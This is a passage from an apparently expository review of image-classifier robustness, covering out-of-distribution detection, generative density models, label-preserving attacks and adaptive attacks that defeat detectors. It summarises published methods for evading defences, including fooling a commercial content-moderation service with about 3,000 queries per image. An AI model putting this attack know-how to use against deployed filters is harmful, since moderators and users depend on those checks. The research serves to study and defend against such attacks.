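| CIFAR-100 photographs | 86.0% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| House numbers | 84.2% | 82.2% | 13.2% |
| Optimised noise | 98.9% | 10.0% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 95.5% | 26.3% | 57.7% |

The figures for ACET differ from those of Hein and colleagues, who used different networks and attacks, so only comparisons within each table are safe. Here the nearby outsiders worked better for natural images, while ACET's optimised noise worked better for both kinds of optimised input. The new method had a test error of 7.52%, compared with 5.79% for plain training.

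The gains were small on ImageNet. The optimal-transport method lowered the mean confidence on OpenImage-O, a collection of unfamiliar photographs, from 43.8% to 35.0%. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet test photographs, the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted fell only from 66.8% to 64.0%. The mean confidence on ImageNet itself rose from 79.7% to 88.9%, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.6%. Tang and colleagues report a calibration error of only 2.7% for this network, which is hard to reconcile with those figures, since the error can't be smaller than the 15-point gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

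## Models of the data itself, used to tell how unusual an input is

Training on noise or ambiguous pictures changes the classifier. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a model of the data that would instead add a second number, $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself. A user could then discount the classifier's confidence whenever $p(x)$ is low.

The earliest evidence also dates from 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), which learns how the digits themselves are distributed as well as how to label them. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The second error rate is higher than that of the maxout network, an ordinary classifier, at the same $\varepsilon$. In an MP-DBM the generative model does the classifying, so the errors can't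 be attributed to a separate classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to resist attack. However, they did not test whether a low $p(x)$ would have identified the altered digits.

### How a PixelCNN scores an altered photograph

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, ran that test on small photographs and clothing pictures. Their model of the data was a PixelCNN, a network that goes through a picture row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it:

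$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

For every value, the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the product is extremely small, and researchers usually report it in bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{3072}$$

If the model gave every value in a photograph a probability of 1/8, the photograph would score 3 bits per dimension. If it treated all 256 levels as equally likely, the score would be 8. Lower scores mean more probable pictures. Small differences matter because, in a picture with 3,072 values, 0.1 bits per dimension changes the probability by a factor of about $2^{307}$.

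To decide whether a picture is unusual, Song and colleagues rank its probability under a PixelCNN among those of the $N$ training pictures. If $T$ training pictures are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is $(T + 1)/(N + 1)$. With 50,000 training pictures and $T = 499$, the p-value is 0.01. Ordinary test photographs had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. Adversarial examples, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels, tended to have lower p-values. The difference was clearest for the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, and smaller for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which change pictures less. The PixelCNN was trained without adversarial examples or access to the classifier under attack.

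Song and colleagues inferred that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie where training data are scarce, but their own control experiment makes this doubtful. Random noise within the same limit as the attacks also pushed photographs out of the training distribution, yet the classifier still got 87% of the noisy photographs right, compared with none under the strongest attack. A low $p(x)$ can therefore reveal that someone has tampered with a picture, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gets it wrong. Song and colleagues also noticed that changes were easy to detect with the PixelCNN only when they made a picture less probable.

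### PixelDefend and the attack that got round it

PixelDefend tries to repair a picture before the classifier receives it. It goes through the values in order and replaces each with the level that the PixelCNN considers most probable, within 16 levels of the original value. An unmodified classifier then labels the repaired picture. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each value by up to 8 levels:

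| Defence | Clean photographs | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, iterated attack | 87% | 32% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% |
| PixelDefend with adversarial training, fast gradient sign | 88% | 69% |

The attacks in the table targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the classifier and the repair step together, but the repair involves thousands of sequential steps, and the gradient vanished as it passed back through them. They spent about ten hours generating 100 attack images, none of which fooled the system. They took this as evidence that images that fool the system are hard to find.

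In fact, only the gradient was hard to find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that a repaired picture $g(x)$ is nearly the same as the original $x$. An attacker can therefore run the real repair step when computing the classifier's answer, but pretend that it does nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

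Each gradient is slightly wrong, but an attack that takes many steps can still succeed. PixelDefend's accuracy dropped to 9%. In the same study, a network adversarially trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argue that defences that repair the picture fail because the classifier that receives the repaired picture is as fragile as before. This argument applies to repairing pictures, but not necessarily to rejecting those with a low $p(x)$.

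### Foreign and blank images score better than real ones

A rejection rule needs unusual inputs to have a low $p(x)$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that they often don't. Most of their experiments used Glow, a generative model that applies an invertible function $f$ to turn a picture into a list of numbers $z$ with a simple bell-curve distribution. The probability density of a picture is then

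$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, then scored other images, in bits per dimension:

| Images scored | CIFAR-10 model | Fashion-MNIST model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training pictures | 3.386 | 2.902 |
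| Its own test pictures | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers / handwritten digits | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |
| A single uniform shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |

The model easily detects noise. But the model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high as it gives CIFAR-10 test photographs, and it gives a plain grey image an even higher density. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate pictures from short codes, also gave higher densities to image collections they were not trained on. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

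This makes the nearly blank fooling images of Kumano and colleagues hard to detect with such a model. As a rough estimate, suppose that altering five pixels adds 1,000 bits in total. That is only 0.33 bits per dimension, so a grey canvas would go from 0.59 to 0.92 and still be far more probable under the model than a real photograph.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house-number result by comparing averages and variances. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, a second-order approximation gives

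$$\text{mean} \log p(\text{house numbers}) - \text{mean} \log p(\text{CIFAR-10}) \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \left( 12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2 \right)$$

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds that of house numbers in the three colour channels. The $\alpha$ values depend on the trained network, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the bell curve. Squares can't be negative, so the approximation gives house numbers the higher density whatever the network has learned. It also predicts that fading a picture towards grey raises its density, and it did for both collections. The approximation is crude and covers only the restricted Glow, although the ordinary Glow has the same problem.

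The PixelDefend results fit this account. Adversarial perturbations and random noise both add fine texture, which lowers the density the model assigns to an image, while removing texture raises it. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that these models capture low-level statistics more than what a picture shows.

### Why the most probable picture is not a typical one

A model can give a picture a high density and still rarely produce one like it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost never occur because vastly more sequences have around 600 heads.

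Pictures made of independent bell-curve values behave the same way. Take 784 values, as in an MNIST digit, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at a point depends only on its distance $r$ from the centre:

$$p(x) \propto e^{-r^2/2}$$

The density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies at a distance between 26 and 30 from it. The squared distance is a sum of 784 terms that average 1, so a typical sample is about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the centre, where the density is lower by a factor of $e^{392}$.

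This happens because shells farther from the centre have much more volume. The density is $e^{294}$ times higher in a thin shell at distance 14 than in an equally thin one at 28, but the outer shell has $2^{783}$, or about $e^{543}$, times the volume. A sample is therefore about $e^{249}$ times more likely to land in the outer shell. If the centre is a uniform grey image, the model gives that image the highest density but almost never generates anything like it.

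Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that rejects inputs for being too probable as well as too improbable. A batch of $M$ pictures passes if

$$\left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training pictures, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance set by resampling held-out pictures. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It worked less well on photographs similar to CIFAR-10, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each held 150 pictures. With a Glow model trained on faces, CIFAR photographs had almost the same densities as the faces, so no threshold could separate them.

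The test needs a batch of images, which is a serious drawback if someone submits a single fooling image. It is also easy to defeat on purpose. A uniform grey image scores 0.6 bits and strong static scores 15.8. If someone starts with the grey image and gradually increases the contrast of added static, the score passes through 3.4 bits, the score of an ordinary training photograph, and static at that contrast passes the test.

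### Images optimised for a high density

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, tested an attack on the density itself. They took meaningless inputs and used a single fast gradient sign step to raise the likelihood that a VAE gave them. The AUROC for telling these inputs from real data by their likelihood was 0 on MNIST and 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST, which means the VAE gave practically every optimised input a higher likelihood than the real images. These inputs are the equivalent of fooling images for a model of $p(x)$.

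Choi and colleagues proposed a score based on five separately trained models, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It is the average log-likelihood minus the variance between the models, so an input does badly if the models disagree about it. They compared WAIC with plain likelihood and with a typicality score, the distance from the shell on which Glow's $z$ values should lie. The table gives the AUROC for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10:

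| Unusual input | Likelihood | Distance from shell | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.938 | 0.123 | 0.956 |
| Faces | 0.756 | 0.229 | 0.997 |
| House numbers | 0.075 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs upside down | 0.506 | 0.440 | 0.504 |

The distance from the shell fails on faces and ImageNet photographs because Glow doesn't map its own training pictures to the theoretical radius of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The average radii for CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces ranged from 42 to 54.

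WAIC also detected the optimised inputs perfectly, but the attack targeted only the likelihood. Choi and colleagues found WAIC's success puzzling because, in a simple bell-curve example, it scores the centre highest, just as likelihood does. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce WAIC's performance, so the result only weakly supports using $p(x)$.

### One generator for each class

Schott and colleagues used generative models to choose the class as well as to judge the input. Their Analysis by Synthesis model (ABS) has ten VAEs, each trained on a single digit. To classify a picture $x$, it searches for the best imitation that each VAE can produce. The search tries 8,000 random codes $z$ and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The score for class $y$ is

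$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2 - \text{KL}(z) \right] + C$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the imitation, $\text{KL}(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes and $C$ is a constant. Because the score depends on a squared distance, a small change to the picture can change it only gradually. Schott and colleagues use this to calculate, for each picture, a perturbation size below which the answer can't change, provided that the search has found the best imitations.

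The model computes confidence with a modified softmax:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left( e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta \right)}$$

When an input is far from every digit, all the exponentials shrink towards zero, only the constant $\eta$ remains, and each class gets 10%. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the nine losing exponentials are negligible. A winning exponential of 80 then gives 90% confidence, but one of 1 gives only 18%. A synthetic input can therefore reach high confidence only if it is close, pixel by pixel, to an image that one of the VAEs can generate. Adding the same modified softmax to ordinary networks did not improve how they handled unrecognisable images, so the protection comes from the VAEs.

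Schott and colleagues compared ABS with the best adversarially trained MNIST network of the time. That network kept about 89% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it classified unrecognisable images with high certainty. It was also as easy to fool as an undefended network under the L2 norm, or when the attacker tried to change as few pixels as possible. ABS did better on both measures. The adversarially trained network was still ahead at the per-pixel limit of 0.3, but a version of ABS that first rounds pixels to black or white overtook it at 0.35. Most adversarial examples for ABS had moved visibly towards the boundary between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too.

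ABS was tested on MNIST, where a generated digit can closely match a real one. Photographs of dogs vary far more, so comparing their pixels with those of a generated dog is much less informative. Diffusion classifiers use a stronger generator, a diffusion model. They add noise to a picture, have the model remove it once for each class label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. This ranks the classes but doesn't show that any of them fits, so a diffusion classifier still needs something like $\eta$ to give low confidence when none does.

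### A density hidden in the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, obtain $p(x)$ from the classifier itself. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits $z_k$, and their joint energy-based model (JEM) uses that level as a density:

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \log Z$$

The constant $Z$ is unknown but the same for every picture. The cat picture from the beginning, with logits 4, 1 and 0, has a first term of 4.07. The teapot, with logits −2, −5 and −6, has a first term of −1.93. Softmax gives both the same confidence, but on this reading the teapot's density is about 400 times lower than the cat's.

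Ordinary training leaves the level of the logits arbitrary, so JEM has to learn it. Training raises the density of real pictures and lowers that of pictures the model generates. To generate them, it starts from random values and repeatedly steps towards higher density, with some noise added:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{a}{2} \nabla_x \log p(x_i) + \text{noise}$$

where $a$ is the step size. These are synthetic inputs, made from the classifier alone. Training thus keeps searching for inputs that wrongly look probable and corrects the model on them, much as ACET does for confident noise. Grathwohl and colleagues themselves compare the process to adversarial training, and report that it makes the classifier more robust to adversarial examples.

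JEM generates recognisable pictures of a chosen class rather than static. On CIFAR-10, their inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated pictures are, was 8.76, slightly above the 8.59 of a purpose-built image generator. Their Fréchet inception distance was worse, at 38.4 against the generator's 25.5. JEM classified 92.9% of test photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of similar design.

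Its density was also the right way round for foreign images. The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Model | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p(x)$ | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| $p(x)$ | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | Standard network | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM's density is much more useful than Glow's, but JEM's confidence separates all three collections better than its density does. For house numbers and CIFAR-100, even the standard network's confidence works better than JEM's density.

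The 2014 proposal has therefore worked only in part. A low $p(x)$ identifies static and many careless alterations, but the test fails on plain images and against an attacker who also optimises the density. Generative models have helped more when they shaped the classifier's outputs, as in ABS and JEM, than as a separate check on its confidence.

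## Images between the two kinds, and detectors tried on them

Some altered images belong to neither kind, because they start from a real picture but end far from the training data. An attacker can make one by slightly changing a picture that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, or by changing an ordinary picture so much that people no longer recognise it while the network keeps its original answer. Both methods produce hard tests for a detector, which receives only the finished image and no record of how it was made.

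### Small changes to unrelated pictures

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, applied a standard adversarial attack to images from outside the training distribution. For example, the starting image $x$ could be a handwritten digit when the network $f$ was trained on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to find a small $\delta$ for which $f(x + \delta)$ is a class chosen at random, and they call the results out-of-distribution adversarial examples. Nearly all of the distance from the training data comes from the starting image.

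The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.99 on ordinary photographs and 0.53 on unaltered out-of-distribution images, so a confidence threshold would reject many of the out-of-distribution images. After the attack, its mean confidence on those images was 1.00, and it assigned them to classes the attacker had chosen.

This defeats detectors that rely on confidence. ODIN, one such detector, divides the logits by a large constant and adjusts the input slightly before it measures the top probability. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, it caught at least 78% of the unaltered outsiders in every collection. When Sehwag and colleagues changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, ODIN missed 69% to 82% of the outsiders made from photographs or digits. With 16 levels, it missed more than 97%. It still caught nearly all the images made from Gaussian noise, but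 it missed nearly all of them on a network of a different design.

A second detector was a classifier trained to give all classes equal probability on generated borderline pictures. It missed 45% to 48% of the altered photographs at 16 levels. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this network's gradients gave the attack too little information, so a better attack might get more of them past the detector.

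They also attacked adversarially trained networks, using the same perturbation budget as in training. The table shows how often the attack reached its randomly chosen target class.

| Starting picture | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2% | 44.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.9% |

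Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its answer stable only within the perturbation budget around each training image. An attack that starts from an image unlike the training data, such as a photograph or noise, begins well outside that region. Attacks on the MNIST network almost always succeed when they start from a photograph, even though they almost always fail when they start from a digit. The CIFAR-10 network is harder to push toward a chosen class. When the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability, the success rate from noise fell from 87.9% to 7.1%, whereas it stayed at 100% on the MNIST network.

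Sehwag and colleagues added a background class to adversarial training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and PGD-altered versions of them, to this class. The success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet photographs dropped from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12, another photograph collection, instead of ImageNet lowered the rate to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over between collections. Training with one outside collection lowered ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point.

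The attack also works without access to gradients. Sehwag and colleagues used 30 harmless images, including digits, clothes and noise, to attack Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. With about 3,000 queries per attack on average, they got the service to assign every image to each of the four objectionable classes, such as "explicit" and "drugs", with a mean confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

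### Large changes that keep the label

Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed both parts of the ordinary attack. If $y$ is the correct label of a picture $x$, the two rules for the altered picture $x'$ are

$$\text{ordinary attack:} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x') \ne y$$

$$\text{reversed attack:} \quad \|x' - x\| \ge \varepsilon_l \;\text{ and }\; f(x') = y$$

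The ordinary attack has an upper limit on the change, while the reversed attack has a lower limit, $\varepsilon_l$. A longer paper with the same title, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), carries out the attack as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the original label.
2. Take a step that lowers this loss, and clip the pixel values to their valid range.
3. If the image is now closer to the original than $\varepsilon_l$, push it outwards to that distance.
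4. Repeat, usually for 60 steps.

PGD also projects the image after each step, but back towards the original. Apart from its starting point, the reversed attack is much like the gradient ascent that produced some of the 2014 fooling images. Borji presents the attack as a link between the two kinds of input.

A large pixel distance doesn't guarantee that people will fail to recognise an image, as the shifted picket fence shows. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives a stricter definition based on an oracle, an ideal judge of what a picture shows. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the oracle's answer changes but the network's output stays the same. Such examples reveal that the network is too insensitive to meaningful changes, whereas ordinary adversarial examples reveal oversensitivity to irrelevant ones. Attacks don't have access to such an oracle,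 so Borji uses distance to make the images and then checks separately whether anyone can recognise them.

### Who else recognises the images

In the main experiment, Borji attacked ResNet-18, a network trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 in the L2 norm. At that limit, the typical change to each of an image's 3,072 values is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. ResNet-18 gave every image its original label, with a confidence of about 1.0, though Borji kept only images that retained their label, as almost all did. These answers count as correct only in the sense that they match the label of the starting picture.

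Two further tests used VGG-11, a network that was not used in the attack, and five people, who could also answer "cannot tell". As a control, Borji gave VGG-11 the same photographs with Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm as the attack's perturbation. The table shows how often each gave the original label.

| Minimum change | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | VGG-11, noise control | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
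| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% |

VGG-11 classifies less than half of the most heavily altered images correctly, but only about 15% of the photographs with equally strong noise. Borji explains that the attack has to use part of its change to keep the label, while random noise has no such constraint. VGG-11 does slightly better on images with a change of 2.5 than on the clean photographs, which suggests that the attack first strengthens features that both networks use.

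The human results come from a pilot with 12 to 23 answers per level of change, so the 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12. People chose "cannot tell" for 83% of those images. The pilot shows a wide gap between people and ResNet-18, but it is too small to tell whether people find the altered images easier than the noisy ones. At a change of 16, people did far worse than VGG-11, so a second network is a poor substitute for human judges.

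How often a second network keeps the original label depends strongly on the dataset. The rate was about 0.97 on MNIST, 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on ImageNet photographs, and on ImageNet it fell to zero for larger changes. Borji attributes the decline to task complexity, but the tests also differed in image size, the networks used and how much the images were changed.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, found the same contrast with four ImageNet networks. Between 43.5% and 94.4% of the altered images kept their label on the network used to make them, depending on the network and the version of the attack, but at most 3.8% did on any other. The images scored below 0.01 against their originals on a standard similarity measure, where identical pictures score 1, but mean confidence was above 85% in all but one of the sixteen combinations of network and attack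 version. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, ordinary adversarial examples transferred better when they had a wider margin, whereas here high confidence on one network did not predict how another would respond.

Nie and colleagues conclude that decision boundaries should shrink to exclude these distant images, whereas ordinary adversarial examples suggest that they should expand. But an ordinary classifier assigns every image to some class, so shrinking the region for "dog" only enlarges the regions for other classes. Excluding the images altogether requires either a background class to put them in or a classifier that gives them low confidence in every class.

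Another method between the two kinds does change the label. In *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020), a generator takes a photograph and a channel of noise and produces an image that differs visibly from the original but keeps some of its colours and patterns. These images fooled a CIFAR-10 network 68.5% to 78.4% of the time, less often than most standard attacks did.

### What detectors make of them

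Borji set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary photographs. The table shows the share of each kind of input that each detector flagged for ResNet-18.

| Input | Low confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, unaltered | 53% | 70% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples (PGD) | 0% | 98% |
| Large label-preserving changes | 0% | 100% |

An energy detector also flagged none of the label-preserving images. It uses the overall level of the logits, as JEM does, and flags images where that level is low. The attack widens the original class's lead, which it can do by raising that class's logit, and this raises the overall level too. If the cat picture's logits went from 4, 1 and 0 to 12, 1 and 0, the level would rise from about 4 to 12, moving the picture further from the range this detector flags.

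The calibration error was close to zero too, because the network was almost 100% confident and its answers all matched the original labels. A calibration test that still counts the original label as correct can't detect that the object has disappeared from the picture.

Feature distance worked much better on ResNet-18, but the result depends on the network and the definition of distance. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 1% of the images at a change of 1 and 50% at a change of 16. A detector based on cosine similarity flagged none of the ResNet-18 images. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two feature vectors, while Mahalanobis distance also takes their lengths into account.

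### Attackers who allow for the detector

These detection rates assume that the attacker ignores the detector. An adaptive attack includes the detector in what it optimises. Borji added the Mahalanobis distance $d$ to the loss $J$, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{minimise } J(x', y) + \lambda \, d(x') \quad \text{subject to } \|x' - x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_l$$

At a change of about 12, a weight of only 0.001 cut the detection rate on ResNet-18 from 100% to 0%. Every image kept its label, and the size of the change stayed almost the same. The images also evaded a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact detector. At a weight of 0.05, however, only 77% of the images kept their label, and a low-confidence threshold flagged 34% of them.

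Another version of the detector, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, also caught none of the adaptive images once its threshold was set properly. It had seemed to resist the attack when Borji set the threshold on the same pictures used to fit it, but with that threshold it wrongly flagged 77% of new ordinary photographs. Kumano and colleagues had earlier optimised nearly blank images to match the features of photographs, which gave a reason to expect this result.

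Adversarial training didn't help either. A network trained this way, with 45% accuracy under PGD, still gave the original label to all the heavily changed images. This is unsurprising, because adversarial training trains a network to keep the same label when an image changes. Adversarial training may even make detection harder. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), which combines it with out-of-distribution detectors, reports that the resulting features are worse at separating out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones.

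### When confidence points the wrong way

Ordinary adversarial examples can make a confidence detector perform worse than chance. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured how well several scores separated attacked photographs from clean ones. The last two rows show the same scores on unaltered images from outside CIFAR-10. All figures are AUROCs.

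| Input | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Consistency | Feature drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, ε = 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| Attacked, ε = 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| Attacked, ε = 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.888 |
| House numbers | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.841 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.811 |

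A confidence detector treats whichever image in a pair the network classifies less confidently as the suspicious one. If the network gives a clean photograph 97% and an attacked one 99.99%, the detector ranks that pair incorrectly. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an AUROC of 0.023 means this happens in about 98% of pairs. The AUROC falls as $\varepsilon$ grows because a larger perturbation budget lets PGD raise the network's confidence in the wrong class further.

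Reversing the detector to flag the most confident images would give an AUROC of 0.977 for the strongest attack but only 0.11 for house numbers. An attacker could also defeat the reversed detector by choosing a smaller margin, so that the image's confidence matches that of ordinary photographs.

The choice of attack therefore matters as much as the choice of detector. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested confidence as a detector on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose images stopped just past the decision boundary, but only 0.50, which is chance, for PGD. Kalita and Singh used different networks and data, which may explain why confidence scored far below chance for PGD in their study.

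Capelli and colleagues also found that a feature-distance detector can rate out-of-distribution images as more typical than in-distribution ones. They used example out-of-distribution images to train a detector to combine distances from several layers of a vision transformer. Its AUROC for distinguishing scenes from CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.99 when the training examples were photographs of other scenes, but 0.03 when they were images of house numbers.

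### Testing whether an answer is stable

Consistency, the fourth score in the table, measures how much the network's answer changes when the picture changes slightly. Kalita and Singh apply six mild alterations, such as a 2-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and record how often the label stays the same and how much the confidence changes. Feature drift measures how much the network's internal features change under the same alterations.

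If the top logit leads by $\gamma$ and an alteration moves the logits by $\Delta$, the label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2} \, \|\Delta\|_2$$

because the top logit must fall, or a rival must rise, by enough to close the gap. For a photograph with a lead of 14.4, the median for CIFAR-10 in Ullah and Khojasteh's measurements, the logits would have to move by at least 10.2. On clean photographs, right and wrong answers with the same lead moved by similar amounts. Consistency therefore added almost nothing to confidence, and by itself it was slightly worse at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.920. An attacked photograph can have a large lead and still be unstable, which is why consistency helps there.

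Kalita and Singh then gave the attack a second goal, to keep the wrong answer stable under the six alterations. With a strong weight on stability and $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the AUROC of consistency dropped from 0.81 to 0.09, but the attack's success rate also fell from 98% to 6%, so most of the stable-looking images no longer fooled the network. With a weaker weight, the attack succeeded 70% of the time and the AUROC was 0.67. Evading this detector therefore made the attack succeed less often, whereas Borji's attack had evaded the Mahalanobis detector without any such loss. The test covered only four networks and one adaptive attack, and Kalita and Singh did not try consistency on altered outsiders or large label-preserving changes.

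### What confidence and distance can catch

Low confidence helps flag many unaltered images from outside the training distribution, as well as adversarial examples near the decision boundary. But an attacker can start from a test photograph, an unrelated picture or noise and produce an input that the model classifies with high confidence, so high confidence is not evidence that an input is ordinary.

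Pixel distance from the training data doesn't reliably detect these images. An adversarial example is too close to a real photograph to stand out, and a large label-preserving change may not move an image farther from the training data than a new photograph would be. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs are typically about $0.25 \times \sqrt{2 \times 3072} \approx 20$ apart, which is more than the largest change in Borji's CIFAR-10 experiment. A threshold low enough to flag every image at a distance of 16 could also flag many new photographs.

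Feature distance can detect confident adversarial examples and large label-preserving changes when the attacker hasn't tried to keep it small, though it was much less reliable on the vision transformer than on ResNet-18. A large feature distance is therefore a good reason to check an input, but if an attacker could have optimised for a small distance, finding one is weak evidence that the input is safe.

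## Measuring everything a network confidently assigns to a class

Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a classifier gives each class far more space than the class's training examples occupy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used synthetic inputs to measure the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They argue that the size of this set explains why adversarial examples exist.

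They call the set the perceptual manifold of a class. For pictures with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the perceptual manifold of class $c$ is

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Nobody can list all its members, so Salvatore and colleagues draw samples from it:

1. Start with noise, giving every pixel value a random level between 0 and 1.
2. Take a step along the gradient that raises $\log p(c \mid x)$.
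3. Clip the values to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes 0.9, and keep the image.

They generated up to a million images this way to estimate the dimension of a set. Each climb stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the samples lie just inside the edge of the set and don't cover its interior.

### Two ways to count dimensions

Strictly speaking, a perceptual manifold has as many dimensions as the picture has pixel values, because the network's confidence changes continuously and an image above the threshold stays above it when any of its pixels change by a small enough amount. This is true of every ordinary network, robust or not. Salvatore and colleagues therefore estimate how many directions the samples spread out in, which is a looser measure of dimension.

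Their first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

Suppose there are three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1. The variances sum to 6 and their squares sum to 18, so the participation ratio is 6²/18 = 2. The ratio would be 3 if the variances were equal and 1 if all the variance lay in one direction. The participation ratio counts directions but gives little weight to those with a small variance.

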